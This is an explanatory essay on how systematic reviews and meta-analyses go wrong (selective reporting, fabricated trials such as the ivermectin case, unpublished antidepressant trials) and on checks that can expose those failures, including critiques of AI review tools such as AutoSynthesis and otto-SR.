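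Rewarding each passed stage check would not remove the pressure to make favourable choices, because favourable and unfavourable choices both pass. Supervising steps reduces the opportunity for gaming only to the extent that each step's specification distinguishes good choices from convenient ones.

The people using the system could also introduce a lean. Ten choices with two options each give 1,024 versions of a review. Software could produce them all with little effort, and a user could publish the most favourable. Where results vary as much as those for gabapentin, a user could get close to the most favourable overall result by taking the most favourable result from each trial, without trying trillions of combinations. If many teams used the same system, a lean it acquired in training could also recur across their reviews, whereas human teams may lean in different directions.

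### Tighter protocols and blind choices

To remove this latitude, Tendal and colleagues recommend that protocols specify the time points and treatment groups, rank the measurement scales in order of preference, and specify how to combine results when several remain. Reviewers would then make these choices before seeing the results, at least in principle.

When a choice has to wait until the team has seen the trial reports, someone can still make it without seeing the numbers. One person or AI system could list each trial's eligible results by scale, time point and type of analysis, leaving out the figures, and another could choose from the list by a written rule. This should keep the figures from influencing the choice, unless the chooser already knows them, as may happen with a famous trial.

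Registration alone does not achieve this. Kanukula and colleagues unexpectedly found that the average position of the chosen result was 0.16 higher, and so more favourable, in reviews with a protocol or an entry in a public register than in reviews with neither. The difference comes from a subgroup of 13 reviews and may not hold up elsewhere. Eleven of the 13 had only an entry in PROSPERO, a register that did not ask teams how they would choose between results. The finding is therefore weak evidence about protocols that do specify how to choose.

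A specific protocol can also commit a team to a poor choice. In Tendal and colleagues' sample, the protocol for a review of humidified air as a treatment for croup specified that symptoms be measured in the week after treatment. The three trials the team found had measured them between 20 minutes and 12 hours after treatment. Following the protocol literally would have left the review with no data. Departing from it was sensible, but the team then had to choose a time point when the results were already available. Tendal and colleagues accept that nobody can foresee everything and ask teams to report such changes openly.

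Rules can work as written and still be bad. Li and colleagues point out that taking only the most commonly used scale is efficient and repeatable but may discard results that matter to patients or doctors. Rules can also introduce bias if their writers already know some of the results, and later checks would then enforce that bias. If a shared protocol had told both tobacco-smoke teams to count significant studies, they might have agreed that the programmes' benefit was unproven, and both could have failed to report a small real benefit.

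## Sound steps applied to unsound evidence

Even a protocol that settles every choice well only tells a team what to do with the studies it finds. Most of the checks described so far assume the premise about evidence, which is that those studies are a sound basis for estimating the real effect. A team can follow its protocol faithfully and still reach a false result because a trial did not happen as its report describes, or because the published trials are an unrepresentative selection of the ones researchers ran.

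### The ivermectin meta-analyses

Ivermectin is a drug for parasitic infections that some doctors hoped would also treat COVID-19. In 2021 several meta-analyses of small trials found that it greatly reduced deaths. One of the trials, by Elgazzar and colleagues in Egypt, reported a risk ratio for death of 0.08, which would mean that ivermectin prevented more than nine deaths in ten. Its results were available only in a preprint, a paper released before peer review. The preprint server withdrew the paper on 14 July 2021, after receiving evidence of plagiarism and anomalies in the data.

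Hill had included this trial in a meta-analysis that had just appeared in print. According to a blog post at NEJM (2022), the medical journal, he offered to retract the paper as soon as the news broke, and to work out what had gone wrong. In the revised version, *Ivermectin for COVID-19* (2022), Hill, Mirchandani and Pilkington removed the doubtful trials in steps:

| Trials pooled | Risk ratio for death (95% interval) |
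|---|---|
| The potentially fraudulent trial alone | 0.08 (0.02 to 0.35) |
| All the others | 0.62 (0.39 to 0.99) |
| The others, without those at high risk of bias | 0.90 (0.57 to 1.42) |
| Only those at low risk of bias | 0.96 (0.56 to 1.66) |

Judging by the width of its interval, the suspect trial would carry about a tenth of the total weight under the common-effect formula. In a rough calculation with that formula, adding the trial to the others moves the pooled risk ratio from 0.62 to about 0.51, and the upper end of the interval from 0.99 to about 0.79. One trial with little weight could therefore make a borderline result look like strong evidence.

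The rest of the apparent benefit disappeared when Hill and colleagues removed trials that an ordinary risk-of-bias assessment had rated poorly, so the standard checks were of some use here. But review teams often keep such trials in the average and lower their certainty rating instead, which means the review still reports a large estimated benefit, though with a warning.

Later evidence supports the bottom row of the table. *The role of ivermectin in the prevention and treatment of SARS-CoV-2 infection*, a meta-analysis of 40 randomised trials, found no significant effect on deaths. Without the trials at high risk of bias, the risk ratio for death was 0.93 (0.74 to 1.18).

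### Why the stage checks passed the suspect trial

Rechecking numbers against the trial report they were copied from does not reveal whether they were invented, because an accurate copy will always match. Risk-of-bias assessors do look at the trial itself, but they rely on the report's account of what the researchers did and judge whether a trial run that way would give a biased answer. Someone who invents the patients can also invent a flawless method of randomisation. Wilkinson, Heal and colleagues (2025), in *INSPECT-SR*, point out that risk-of-bias tools are not designed to find untrustworthy trials and do not seem to find them.

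*Impact of a Research Integrity Assessment (RIA) of Randomized Controlled Trials* (Weibel, Meybohm and colleagues, 2026) compared risk-of-bias ratings with a separate assessment of research integrity for 150 trials of COVID-19 treatments. Of the 61 trials that passed the integrity assessment, 38% were rated at low risk of bias and 23% at high risk. Of the 89 that did not pass, 30% were rated at low risk and 21% at high risk. In these trials, the risk-of-bias rating was a poor guide to whether a trial had passed the integrity assessment.

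Cruciani and colleagues explain in a *Correction* to their ivermectin meta-analysis how they came to include the Egyptian trial. They had assessed the trials for risk of bias and used GRADE to rate the certainty of the evidence as low or very low. They still included the trial because, when they submitted the paper in August 2021, they did not know that its preprint had been withdrawn the month before. A quick search for retraction notices would have revealed the withdrawal, but only because other people had already examined the data.

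In *The lesson of ivermectin*, Lawrence, Meyerowitz-Katz and colleagues (2021) drew the broader conclusion, stated in the subtitle, that meta-analyses based on summary data alone are "inherently unreliable". According to the summary in *Translational stewardship in pandemic therapeutics*, they argued that the ivermectin literature showed the danger of pooling summary data from studies of uneven reliability while the public was demanding answers.

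Very different sets of patient records can produce the same summary data. Suppose someone has real records for 20 untreated patients, 4 of whom had a heart attack, and copies each record five times. The report will show that 20 of 100 patients had a heart attack, as an honest report might. If the treated group's records are copied in the same way, the trial will get about five times the weight it should. Anyone who opened the patient records would see the duplicates, but nobody could detect them from the two totals.

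Summary data can still expose some impossible results. If 20 patients rate their pain in whole numbers, their ratings must add up to a whole number. A reported average of 3.48 must therefore be wrong, because the nearest possible averages are 3.45 and 3.50. The test stops working at 100 patients, when any average to two decimal places is possible, and it cannot distinguish fabrication from a typing error. "Inherently unreliable" is therefore a little strong, but a team that has only the published totals can rule out only the clumsier kinds of fabrication.

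### Antidepressants in the journals and in the regulator's files

Published trials can all be genuine and still give a false picture if the unpublished ones found something different. Researchers can seldom measure this distortion, because they would need a list of every trial, published or not. Such a list exists for new drugs in the United States, because a company seeking approval must report the results of all its pre-approval efficacy trials to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

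In 2008 Turner and colleagues used these files to study 12 antidepressants. They pooled the results in the FDA's reviews, then pooled the results of the same trials as the journals had reported them. Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022), in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, did the same for four newer drugs. The figures below are standardized mean differences between drug and placebo:

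| | Trials in FDA files | Effect in journals | Effect in FDA files |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 older drugs | 74 | 0.41 | 0.31 |
| 4 newer drugs | 30 | 0.29 | 0.24 |
| 4 newer drugs, clearly approved doses only | Fewer doses from the same set | 0.33 | 0.33 |

For the older antidepressants, the effect reported in journals was about a third larger than in the FDA's files. The difference in effect size ranged from 0.03 for one drug to 0.22 for another. The antidepressants beat placebo in both sets of data, so a reader who only wanted to know whether they work at all would have reached the same answer from either.

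Part of the difference came from unpublished trials. *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials* reports that 23 of the 74 trials had no published results. Publication depended heavily on the findings. The FDA judged 38 of the trials positive, and all but one of those appeared in journals, according to *Effectiveness of antidepressants*. Of the trials that the FDA did not judge positive, only 11% were published with their disappointing results intact.

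Vilazodone, one of the newer drugs, is the clearest case. The company ran seven trials, but only the two positive ones were published. A reviewer who found every published trial would still have missed the five negative ones. The pooled effect was 0.28 in the journals and 0.16 in the FDA's files.

Other trials were published, but with changed results. Two trials of desvenlafaxine were negative when analysed as planned. The company published them only as a single combined analysis, which used a different statistical method for patients who dropped out and gave a significant result. Turner and colleagues pooled the results of the original analyses and found an effect of 0.10, with an interval from -0.08 to 0.28.

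Reporting has improved. Among trials that the FDA did not judge positive, the share reported faithfully rose from 11% for older drugs to 47% for newer ones, and Turner and colleagues found no reporting bias for the two newest drugs. They suggest that rules requiring companies to register trials in advance and post results likely contributed, though these drugs had also attracted lawsuits and unusual scrutiny.

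The last row of the table is harder to interpret, even though it looks more favorable. It includes only doses that the FDA had unambiguously approved, and the FDA approves doses partly because they did well in trials. Leaving out the other doses removes many of the negative results that the journals were likely to omit.

Both columns could come from teams that followed their protocols without mistakes, if one protocol required a search of the journals and the other required the use of the regulator's files. A protocol can therefore fix some of this problem by requiring a search of regulatory documents. That helps with drug trials run for approval, but less with trials that companies run after approval, which Turner and colleagues did not study, and not at all with treatments such as psychotherapy that no drug regulator reviews.

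### When later trials disagree

These two cases show that faithful reviews can be wrong, but not how often, since people know about them because something went wrong. Researchers can estimate how often by comparing meta-analyses on many subjects with large trials that came afterwards. LeLorier, Grégoire and colleagues did this in *Discrepancies between meta-analyses and subsequent large randomized, controlled trials* (1997), comparing 40 outcomes from 12 trials of at least 1,000 patients each with the results of 19 earlier meta-analyses on the same questions.

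When a meta-analysis had found a significant benefit, the large trial also found one 68% of the time. When the meta-analysis had found none, the trial also found none 67% of the time. Critics of meta-analysis have often quoted these figures as a failure rate of about one in three.

A meta-analysis and a large trial can disagree about whether a treatment works even when both estimate the same effect without bias. If the treatment does work and each has an 80% chance of detecting the benefit, one will detect it and the other miss it 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of the time. Counting such disagreements is therefore too harsh a test, and it is fairer to check whether the two estimates differ by more than chance would explain. LeLorier and colleagues found that they did for 5 of the 40 outcomes, or about 12%, when chance alone would produce about two. None of the disagreements involved a significant benefit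 on one side and a significant harm on the other.

The best-known reversal involved injecting magnesium after a suspected heart attack. In 1991 Teo, Yusuf and colleagues pooled seven small trials of the treatment. Of the 657 patients who received magnesium, 25 (3.8%) died, compared with 53 of 644 (8.2%) in the control groups, so it seemed to cut the odds of death by more than half. A trial of about 2,300 patients in 1992 also found fewer deaths with magnesium. But ISIS-4, a trial of 58,050 patients published in 1995, found death rates of 7.6% with magnesium and 7.2% without it.

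The 1991 result can be explained without assuming that the team made a mistake. Their meta-analysis included 78 deaths in total, while ISIS-4 recorded more than 4,300. If small trials with disappointing results had gone unpublished, as later happened with vilazodone, an accurate average of the published trials would have been too favourable.

But a large trial is one more piece of evidence, and it may have studied something slightly different from the earlier trials. Defenders of magnesium argued that patients in ISIS-4 received it too late, often after clot-dissolving drugs, when the damage it might prevent had already occurred. If they were right, the meta-analysis and the trial could both have been correct about their own patients. The MAGIC trial (2002) tested this objection by comparing early magnesium with placebo in 6,213 high-risk patients. The death rates were 15.3% with magnesium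 and 15.2% with placebo. The objection failed, but showing that required another large trial, and most disputes of this kind never get one.

Another way to measure the failure is to see how pooled results change when retracted trials are removed. Wilkinson and colleagues cite a study of 847 systematic reviews that had each included at least one trial later retracted. Removing the retracted trials changed the size of the effect in 16% of the meta-analyses and its direction in about 8%. These reviews were selected because they contained a retracted trial, so the rates among all reviews must be lower. But journals can take years to retract a bad trial and may never do so, so the study would have missed many unreliable trials.

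### A stage for testing the trials

An obvious response is to add a stage for checking whether each trial can be trusted. Wilkinson and colleagues developed such a stage, called INSPECT-SR, for reviews of randomised trials. They began with a long list of possible checks, tried them on trials in Cochrane reviews, surveyed experts in two rounds, and kept 21 that most of the experts considered useful.

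| Area | Examples of what the reviewer asks |
|---|---|
| Notices after publication | Has the journal retracted the trial, or others by the same team? |
| Conduct and governance | Did the researchers register the trial in time? Could they have recruited that many patients? |
| Text and figures | Does the report contain copied text or altered images? |
| Results | Are the patient numbers consistent? Are any averages impossible? |

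Two reviewers work through the checks independently, before extracting data, and then agree on a judgement of no concerns, some concerns or serious concerns. They exclude trials with serious concerns, and test whether the result changes when they also leave out those with some concerns. They have no formula for turning the 21 answers into a judgement. For example, whether an exact split between treated and untreated patients is suspicious depends on how the trial randomised them. If 200 patients were assigned by tossing a coin, they would divide 100 to 100 only about 6% of the time, but many trials use methods designed to keep the groups equal, which make an exact split normal.

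Weibel and colleagues had earlier built a similar tool, the Research Integrity Assessment, and in 2026 they reported the results of applying it to 206 studies from 23 reviews of COVID-19 drugs. Only 57 raised no concern. The team excluded 59, put 79 on hold pending answers to their questions, and found that 11 were not randomised trials, which ordinary screening should have caught. Nine of those 11 were in one review of drugs that prevent blood clots.

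The team then recalculated 20 meta-analyses using only the trials that raised no concern. The median number of trials in a meta-analysis fell from seven to two. The overall interpretation changed in nine of the 20, usually because the result had become less precise or because no trials were left. These are some of the meta-analyses of deaths, with risk ratios or odds ratios as the original reviews reported them:

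| Treatment (lead author of review) | Studies before | Ratio before (95% interval) | Trials after | Ratio after (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ivermectin (Izcovich) | 12 | 0.50 (0.28 to 0.88) | 1 | 0.33 (0.01 to 8.05) |
| Ivermectin (Popp) | 2 | 0.60 (0.14 to 2.51) | 0 | None |
| Drugs against blood clots (Waheed) | 9 | 0.63 (0.54 to 0.72) | 1 | 1.08 (0.85 to 1.38) |
| Colchicine (Kow) | 9 | 0.76 (0.53 to 1.07) | 3 | 1.01 (0.93 to 1.10) |
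| Interleukin-6 blockers (Yu) | 16 | 0.88 (0.82 to 0.95) | 4 | 0.84 (0.78 to 0.91) |
| Steroids (Wagner) | 9 | 0.89 (0.80 to 1.00) | 4 | 0.90 (0.84 to 0.97) |

The assessment removed the apparent benefit of anti-clotting drugs and colchicine, but not that of interleukin-6 blockers and steroids. For ivermectin, it removed nearly all the evidence. The remaining interval is compatible with both preventing 99% of deaths and increasing them eightfold. This reflects the uncertainty better than a confident estimate of 0.50, but more and better trials were needed to establish whether the drug works.

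Failing the assessment is weak evidence that a trial's results are false. Of the 59 exclusions, 51 were for missing or late registration and eight were for retraction. None was for implausible methods or results. Weibel and colleagues stress that an unregistered trial is not necessarily fraudulent. Unless a trial was registered before recruitment, though, nobody can verify what the researchers had planned to measure.

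The trials on hold are even harder to interpret, since the only problem with most of them was unclear documentation, typically about ethics approval. The team sent 165 queries to trial authors and received 35 replies, which resolved the concern in 28 cases. Authors with their paperwork in order were probably more likely to reply, but the high proportion of concerns resolved suggests that many of those who did not reply had also run genuine trials.

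### Whether another stage ends the problem

The new stage has the same weaknesses as the others, including that its reviewers can disagree. In Weibel and colleagues' first round, a beginner and a more experienced reviewer assessed each trial separately. The beginners found no concern in 8 of the 206 studies, while the experienced reviewers found none in 39. They disagreed about whether the results were plausible for 49% of the trials that both had assessed, and their agreement was barely better than chance. Of all the judgements they made, this was the closest to detecting invented data. The researchers had not planned to use a third assessor but had to bring one in.

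It is also hard to find out how well such a check works. When 40 people tried INSPECT-SR, 93% thought their judgements were reasonable, but that is weak evidence that the judgements were right. Wilkinson and colleagues advise against testing accuracy by comparing the judgements with a list of retracted trials, because whether a journal retracts a paper is partly arbitrary. Reviewers can settle a dispute about data extraction by opening the trial report, but they usually have no equivalent source for settling a dispute about whether a trial is trustworthy.

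Suppose, with invented figures, that 10 of every 100 trials are unreliable, and that the new stage rejects 6 of those 10 along with 5% of the sound trials. About 4.5% of the trials that pass are unreliable. In a review of six trials, the chance of including at least one unreliable trial falls from 47% to 24%. That is a worthwhile improvement, but the review still depends on the assumption that its trials can be trusted, and a pass does not show which reviews include an unreliable trial.

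The figure could also get worse, because forgers can learn from a public list of checks what to avoid. If they adapted so that the stage caught only 2 in 10, the chance would return to about 42%. Wilkinson and colleagues expect their tool to detect and deter many more fake trials than it helps to create, since forgers have so far been able to assume that nobody would look. That seems reasonable for now, though they acknowledge that nobody knows how well people or language models could write a fake trial that passes.

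Some of the added checks reduce the problem rather than just moving it, because they use records that the trial's authors do not control. A registry dates each entry itself, so a researcher cannot backdate a registration to before recruitment began. The FDA's files have the same advantage over journal articles. Checks of a report's internal consistency are weaker, because one person can write the whole report and make it consistent. Checks of patient records fall somewhere in between, because those records can also be forged, but inventing several hundred believable patients is harder than inventing four believable totals.

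None of this helps with honestly reported trials whose results are wrong, like the five hypothetical heart-drug trials that relied on flawed hospital records. All five teams could have registered their trials, obtained ethics approval and reported every patient truthfully, and the trials would then pass all 21 checks. Exposing the flaw would require evidence that did not depend on those records, such as a trial that confirmed each heart attack with its own blood tests.

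## Checks on the whole result

A whole-result check tests the final estimate or conclusion rather than one stage. It does not depend on a specification for each stage, so it can catch a fault that nobody thought to forbid. The check that takes the least work is to start from the conclusion and work out what would have to be wrong for it to fail.

### Working backwards from the conclusion

The upper end of the heart-drug interval is 0.0252 below zero. Rearranging the earlier formula for errors in a trial's result gives the error in trial j that would close this gap:

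threshold for trial j = 0.0252 × W / Wⱼ

To find the error that would bring the estimate itself to zero, an auditor replaces 0.0252 with 0.161.

| Trial | Error that brings the interval to zero | Error that brings the estimate to zero |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.21 | 1.34 |
| B | 0.33 | 2.10 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.34 |
| D | 1.32 | 8.40 |
| E | 0.08 | 0.53 |

By this measure, the auditor should check trial C first, then E. An error of 0.05 in trial C is only half that trial's standard error.

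The order is less clear if the auditor counts heart attacks instead. Suppose heart attacks were rare in every trial and the two groups were equal in size. Trial C would then have recorded about 186 heart attacks with the drug and 216 without, and trial A about 42 and 62. Ten more heart attacks among the treated patients in any one of trials A, B, C or E would extend the interval to zero, and ten more in D would very nearly do so. If the likely mistake grows with the size of the trial, as swapping the groups does, trial C deserves the first check. Every trial deserves about the same attention if the likely mistake is leaving out a few patients.

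Phillippo and colleagues developed this kind of calculation into threshold analysis, a method for guidelines that choose between several treatments. The analyst calculates how fast the recommended treatment's estimated lead over each rival shrinks as one study's result changes. Dividing the lead by that rate gives the change at which the rival would overtake the recommended treatment. The analyst then judges whether bias or chance could plausibly have changed the study's result by that much. A guideline panel that recommends whichever treatment has the best estimate would use the right-hand column of the table, where the heart-drug review looks much sturdier.

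Thresholds for single trials can mislead if several trials are wrong in the same direction. An error of 0.025 shared by all five trials, about 2.5% in each risk ratio, would be enough to make the interval reach zero. The flawed hospital records in the earlier example would produce a shared error of this kind. A threshold also gives only the size of error that matters, so someone still has to check the trial report to find out whether the error is there.

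### Leaving out one trial at a time

In a leave-one-out analysis, the team pools the results again without trial A, then without trial B, and so on. As the table of lost trials showed, removing either A or C makes the interval for the heart drug include the value for no effect.

Leave-one-out analysis and threshold analysis can identify different trials as important. Trial E has the second-lowest threshold, because a slightly worse result in a trial that size would remove the finding. Yet omitting E strengthens the finding, so a team relying on leave-one-out analysis might conclude that the benefit does not depend on E. Leave-one-out analysis shows the effect of omitting a trial, but an error in the trial's result can affect the finding more than omitting it would.

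A duplicate can also make a fragile review look robust. Suppose trial A is listed twice, under different authors. Removing one copy leaves the other, so the interval still excludes zero. The interval also still excludes zero when trial C is removed, because the second copy of A compensates. None of the six removals changes the conclusion, whereas two of the five did when the list was correct.

Both analyses need a result and a weight for every trial, so neither can include a trial that the team never found. An auditor can calculate how large a hypothetical missing trial would have to be, as in the earlier example, but has no data on whether such a trial exists. Egger's test gives some indirect evidence by checking whether smaller trials report larger effects, which is the pattern PET-PEESE tries to correct. That pattern can also appear for reasons other than missing trials, such as small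 trials enrolling sicker patients who benefit more, and with only five trials the test would be unlikely to detect it.

### Repeating the whole review

A second team could find the missing trial by repeating the review from the beginning. One reason Cochrane gives for reporting methods clearly is that others can then replicate them and try to verify the results.

If the second team follows the same protocol and gets a different result, either someone made a mistake or the protocol left a choice open. If the second team receives only the question and writes its own protocol, repeating the review also tests the first team's choices, but a disagreement is harder to interpret. The two reviews on protecting children from tobacco smoke were an accidental repetition of this kind, and Rosen and Suhami had to trace 35 studies to explain the differences.

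Agreement between two teams is weaker evidence that their conclusion is correct if they share a source of error. Suppose a fifth of reviews reach the wrong conclusion, only one wrong conclusion is possible, and the two teams err independently. About 6% of the pairs that agree will be wrong. If half of the wrong conclusions come from something both teams share, such as a fabricated trial that both include, about 14% will be. Two reviews of the same question nearly always share the published trials and usually some databases. If both teams use the same AI model, they may also share its misreadings.

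Overlap between confidence intervals is too lenient a test of whether two reviews of the same trials are consistent, though teams often use it. A confidence interval allows for the results that other patients might have given, but here the patients are the same, so two faultless teams using the same trials, results and model should get the same number. The team that swapped the groups in trial C got an interval of 0.86 to 1.13, which overlaps the careful team's interval of 0.74 to 0.98 despite the serious mistake. Teams learn more by comparing the two lists of trials, then the result taken from each trial, and only then the pooled estimates.

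### Planting known errors

An auditor can estimate how many errors remain in a review by planting some and counting how many a checker finds. Suppose the auditor changes 10 of the 120 extracted numbers in a copy of the table, and the checker finds 8 of them along with 4 real errors. If real errors are as easy to find as planted ones, the checker has found about 80% of the real ones, so there were about five and about one remains.

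Planting ten errors gives only a rough estimate of a checker's detection rate. A checker who finds 8 of the 10 could have a true detection rate anywhere from 44% to 97%, which would mean between four and nine real errors. Even a checker who finds all ten could be missing a quarter of such errors.

So far this tests only extraction. To test the whole review, the auditor can plant an error early and follow it to the end. For example, the auditor might add a second report of trial A with different authors, then check whether anyone merges it with the first and, if nobody does, how far the pooled estimate moves. This is one of the few ways to test hand-offs directly. An auditor could go further and invent a set of trial reports, using patient data simulated from a known effect, then compare the review's conclusion with that effect.

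Realistic errors are hard to plant. A misplaced decimal point is easy to plant and fairly easy to find. A disguised duplicate or a subtly forged trial is harder to write, and people tend to plant the kinds of errors they already know about. If a language model writes the errors and a copy of the same model looks for them, the detection rate may be high for that reason alone. An invented literature contains only the faults its designer put there, so a good score on it is weak evidence that the same review process would catch fraud or selective publication in real literature.

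### AutoSynthesis and a human review of the same question

Developers of AI review systems can repeat a published human review and compare both the stages and the final result. Taherinezhad, Maier and colleagues (2026) did this in *AUTOSYNTHESIS* with a system that takes a research question, searches for and screens studies, extracts their data and pools the results. They asked it whether messages written by language models are more persuasive than those written by people, and compared its answer with a 2025 meta-analysis by Hölbling and colleagues. A positive effect favours the language models.

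| | Human review | AutoSynthesis |
|---|---|---|
| Studies | 7 | 8 |
| Effect sizes | 12 | 20 |
| Pooled effect (95% interval) | 0.020 (-0.048 to 0.093) | 0.143 (0.059 to 0.226) |
| Egger's test, p-value | 0.018 | 0.006 |

Taherinezhad and colleagues call the two conclusions broadly similar because the intervals overlap and the estimates differ by less than 0.20, a tolerance that an earlier project had used for reanalyses. This standard seems too generous. The human review found no clear difference between the two kinds of message, but AutoSynthesis found that the language models were more persuasive. The intervals overlap only from 0.059 to 0.093, about a quarter of the human review's interval. With a tolerance of 0.20, any estimate from -0.18 to 0.22 would have counted as agreement, so even a finding that people are more persuasive could have qualified.

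AutoSynthesis's recall looked respectable at 71%, since it included five of the seven studies in the human review. Its search missed a sixth, and it could not retrieve the full text of the seventh. It also included three studies that the human review had not. One was newer than the human search, and another was a preprint from a source the human team had not searched. The third measured which messages people preferred rather than which persuaded them, and the researchers accept that including it was a mistake. After allowing for such differences, they put recall at six of seven, which apparently credits the system with the study whose full text it could not retrieve.

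The researchers attribute most of the disagreement between the two reviews to the search and the missing full texts. That may be right, but the effect sizes taken from shared studies also differed. The researchers could match only seven, and the correlation between the two sets was 0.69. The 95% interval for that correlation runs from about -0.13 to 0.95, so it is weak evidence that the extraction was sound. Pooling only the matched results from each review would show how much of the disagreement comes from extraction.

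AutoSynthesis checks its extraction stage with an agent that confirms each number appears in the paper, corrects wrong values and removes any it cannot verify. This guards against invented figures, but the system could still choose a different eligible result from the one the human team used.

The leave-one-out analysis did not reveal the problem either. The pooled effect stayed between about 0.13 and 0.16 whatever was removed, and the researchers concluded that no single study had undue influence. The human estimate of 0.020 is far below that range. The analysis may also not have tested the removal of whole studies. The researchers describe k recalculations and elsewhere use k for the 20 effect sizes, so each recalculation may have dropped one effect size while keeping others from the same study.

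AutoSynthesis could be closer to the truth than the human review, because it had newer evidence. The effect also seems to depend on the subject of the messages (0.33 for general persuasion, 0.18 for politics and -0.02 for health), so two reviews with different mixtures of studies could both average their studies correctly and still disagree. The comparison was not fully independent, because the two teams had members in common and the human review's lead author helped to judge the differences. It also covered only one question, and Taherinezhad and colleagues acknowledge that they had too few benchmark reviews to show that the system performs well in general.

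### otto-SR and twelve Cochrane reviews

Cao and colleagues (2025) report a larger comparison in *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*. Their system, otto-SR, screens articles, extracts data and assesses risk of bias. They compared it with graduate-level researchers on screening 32,357 records from five reviews and extracting 4,495 data points from seven.

| | otto-SR | Human researchers |
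|---|---|---|
| Eligible studies kept | 96.7% | 81.7% |
| Ineligible records rejected | 97.9% | 98.1% |
| Data points extracted correctly | 93.1% | 79.7% |

The standard for screening was the original reviews' own decisions, so a system would lose marks for keeping an eligible study that those reviewers had wrongly rejected. The standard for extraction was better, because people who did not know the source of each answer settled the disagreements. Agreement on risk of bias in randomised trials was 0.98 on Gwet's AC2, which is related to AC1, a measure that can be very high when most answers fall in one category.

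Cao and colleagues then used otto-SR to repeat and update the main analysis of each of the 12 reviews in one issue of Cochrane's database, which involved 146,276 records. otto-SR found 114 eligible studies, compared with the original teams' 64. The pooled result became statistically significant in two reviews and stopped being significant in one.

A change in three of 12 reviews is not a failure rate. The researchers were updating the reviews as well as repeating them, so some of the extra studies may have appeared after the original searches. The original teams may have missed others or had reason to exclude them. Each explanation would support a different judgment of otto-SR, and the totals do not show how many studies each one accounts for.

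Cao and colleagues also state that two people verified otto-SR's screening and extraction before the new meta-analyses that produced the three changed results. A conference abstract by Cao in May 2026 presents the same three changes as findings that otto-SR generated and calls its performance "superhuman", but does not mention this verification. The stage scores measure otto-SR alone, but the final results include the work of the two human checkers, so they don't show how often the conclusions would have been right without them.

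The researchers report that otto-SR wrongly excluded a median of zero studies per review, with an upper quartile of 0.25. By the usual quartile calculation, this means three of the 12 reviews lost at least one study, which the median doesn't show. Losing one study could matter in reviews that had only about five each.

Critics have focused on the scope of the claims. The first abstract, which Price (2025) reposted, described an "end-to-end" workflow from search to analysis. In a *Nature* news report that Price excerpted, Justin Clark of Bond University objected that the system did only two of a review's big tasks and left out designing the review, searching, assessing bias, analysing the data and writing up. The later version adds bias assessment and claims to automate three tasks.

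Independent repetition would help, but outsiders have had little opportunity. UBC Wiki's *Otto-SR*, a page for health librarians, describes the tool as unreleased as of 2026, and the librarian who compiled it could not assess the system without access. The problem is wider than one system. Lai, Sousa-Pinto and colleagues, in *Large language models for systematic reviews were reported to perform well*, found that such reports rarely came with safeguards that others could verify. (Cao is one of their co-authors.)

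*Cochrane Evaluation of (Semi-) Automated Review Methods (CESAR)* describes a plan to test several AI tools against human-only work in abstract screening, full-text screening, and extraction within reviews. The researchers intend to measure the number and impact of errors, and whether each tool gives stable answers. Unlike the otto-SR figures, their data could show which errors at these stages affected a review's result and by how much.

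### Matches that come from errors that cancel

Even if an AI system matched a human review almost exactly, its errors might have cancelled, and this is the main objection to relying on the match. In the heart-drug review, a team that misses trial A gets an interval for the risk ratio that includes 1, meaning no effect. If the team also counts trial C twice, it gets a risk ratio of 0.87 (0.78 to 0.98), which closely matches the correct 0.85 (0.74 to 0.98). In the next review, a missed trial and a duplicate might push the estimate in the same direction instead of cancelling.

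The same difficulty appeared in the mathematics experiments, where models often reached the right answer through faulty reasoning. It is worse for reviews because testers usually have few of them. A system that matched 12 reviews out of 12 could still fail on as many as 22% of similar reviews. Matches are even less informative when the measure of success is coarse. If nine of the 12 reviews had found a benefit, a program that always reported a benefit would match nine times without reading anything.

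Stage checks and whole-result checks fail in different ways, so each can catch some of what the other misses. In the heart-drug review, the team that made two errors would pass a comparison of final results, but comparing its list of trials with a correct list would reveal both errors. A stage check can pass a number under the wrong heading when nobody has specified the right one, but comparison with a second team that extracted the right result would expose the difference.

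That reply works only if the tester keeps the intermediate outputs and compares them too. Xie and colleagues tested MetaRigor end to end, but they scored facts from several stages and not conclusions. The otto-SR study has both stage scores and final results, but humans made corrections between the two. To connect stage scores to final results, a tester would have to run the system without correction, record the result, then correct one stage at a time and see which corrections change the conclusion.

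### Which checks can expose which failures

Each of the five premises needs a different combination of checks:

| Premise | Example of a failure | Checks that can expose it | Main weakness of those checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks: a pass means the stage met its specification | Screeners miss an eligible trial | Independent second screening; planted eligible records; a repeat with a new search | Both screeners or searches may miss the same trial |
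| Tolerance: remaining errors barely move the result | A small error in trial C removes the benefit | Threshold analysis; leave-one-out analysis | They cover only trials the team found, usually one at a time |
| Hand-offs: outputs keep their meaning | Hospital deaths appear under a heading for 90-day deaths | Tracing full labels; planted duplicates; a repeat from the trial reports | A second team may misread the same label |
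| Choices: the specifications lead to one conclusion | A team picks the most favourable time point | Running every permitted analysis; a repeat by a team given only the question | Someone has to decide which analyses are defensible |
| Evidence: the studies are a sound basis | A trial is fabricated, or the negative trials are unpublished | Integrity checks; regulators' files; Egger's test; a later large trial | Outside records are often missing, and a large trial may never happen |

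The tolerance checks are the quickest, because an auditor can do them in a few minutes from the extraction table. Their results also help the auditor decide how much effort to put into the other checks. If an error of 0.05 in one trial would remove the finding, a full repetition may be worth the effort. It is less necessary if the conclusion could survive the loss of any three trials.

The evidence row is the hardest to cover because threshold analysis, leave-one-out analysis and repetition from the published reports all reuse the same trials. Many teams could repeat the heart-drug review and find the same 15% benefit, even if it came entirely from the hospitals' flawed records.
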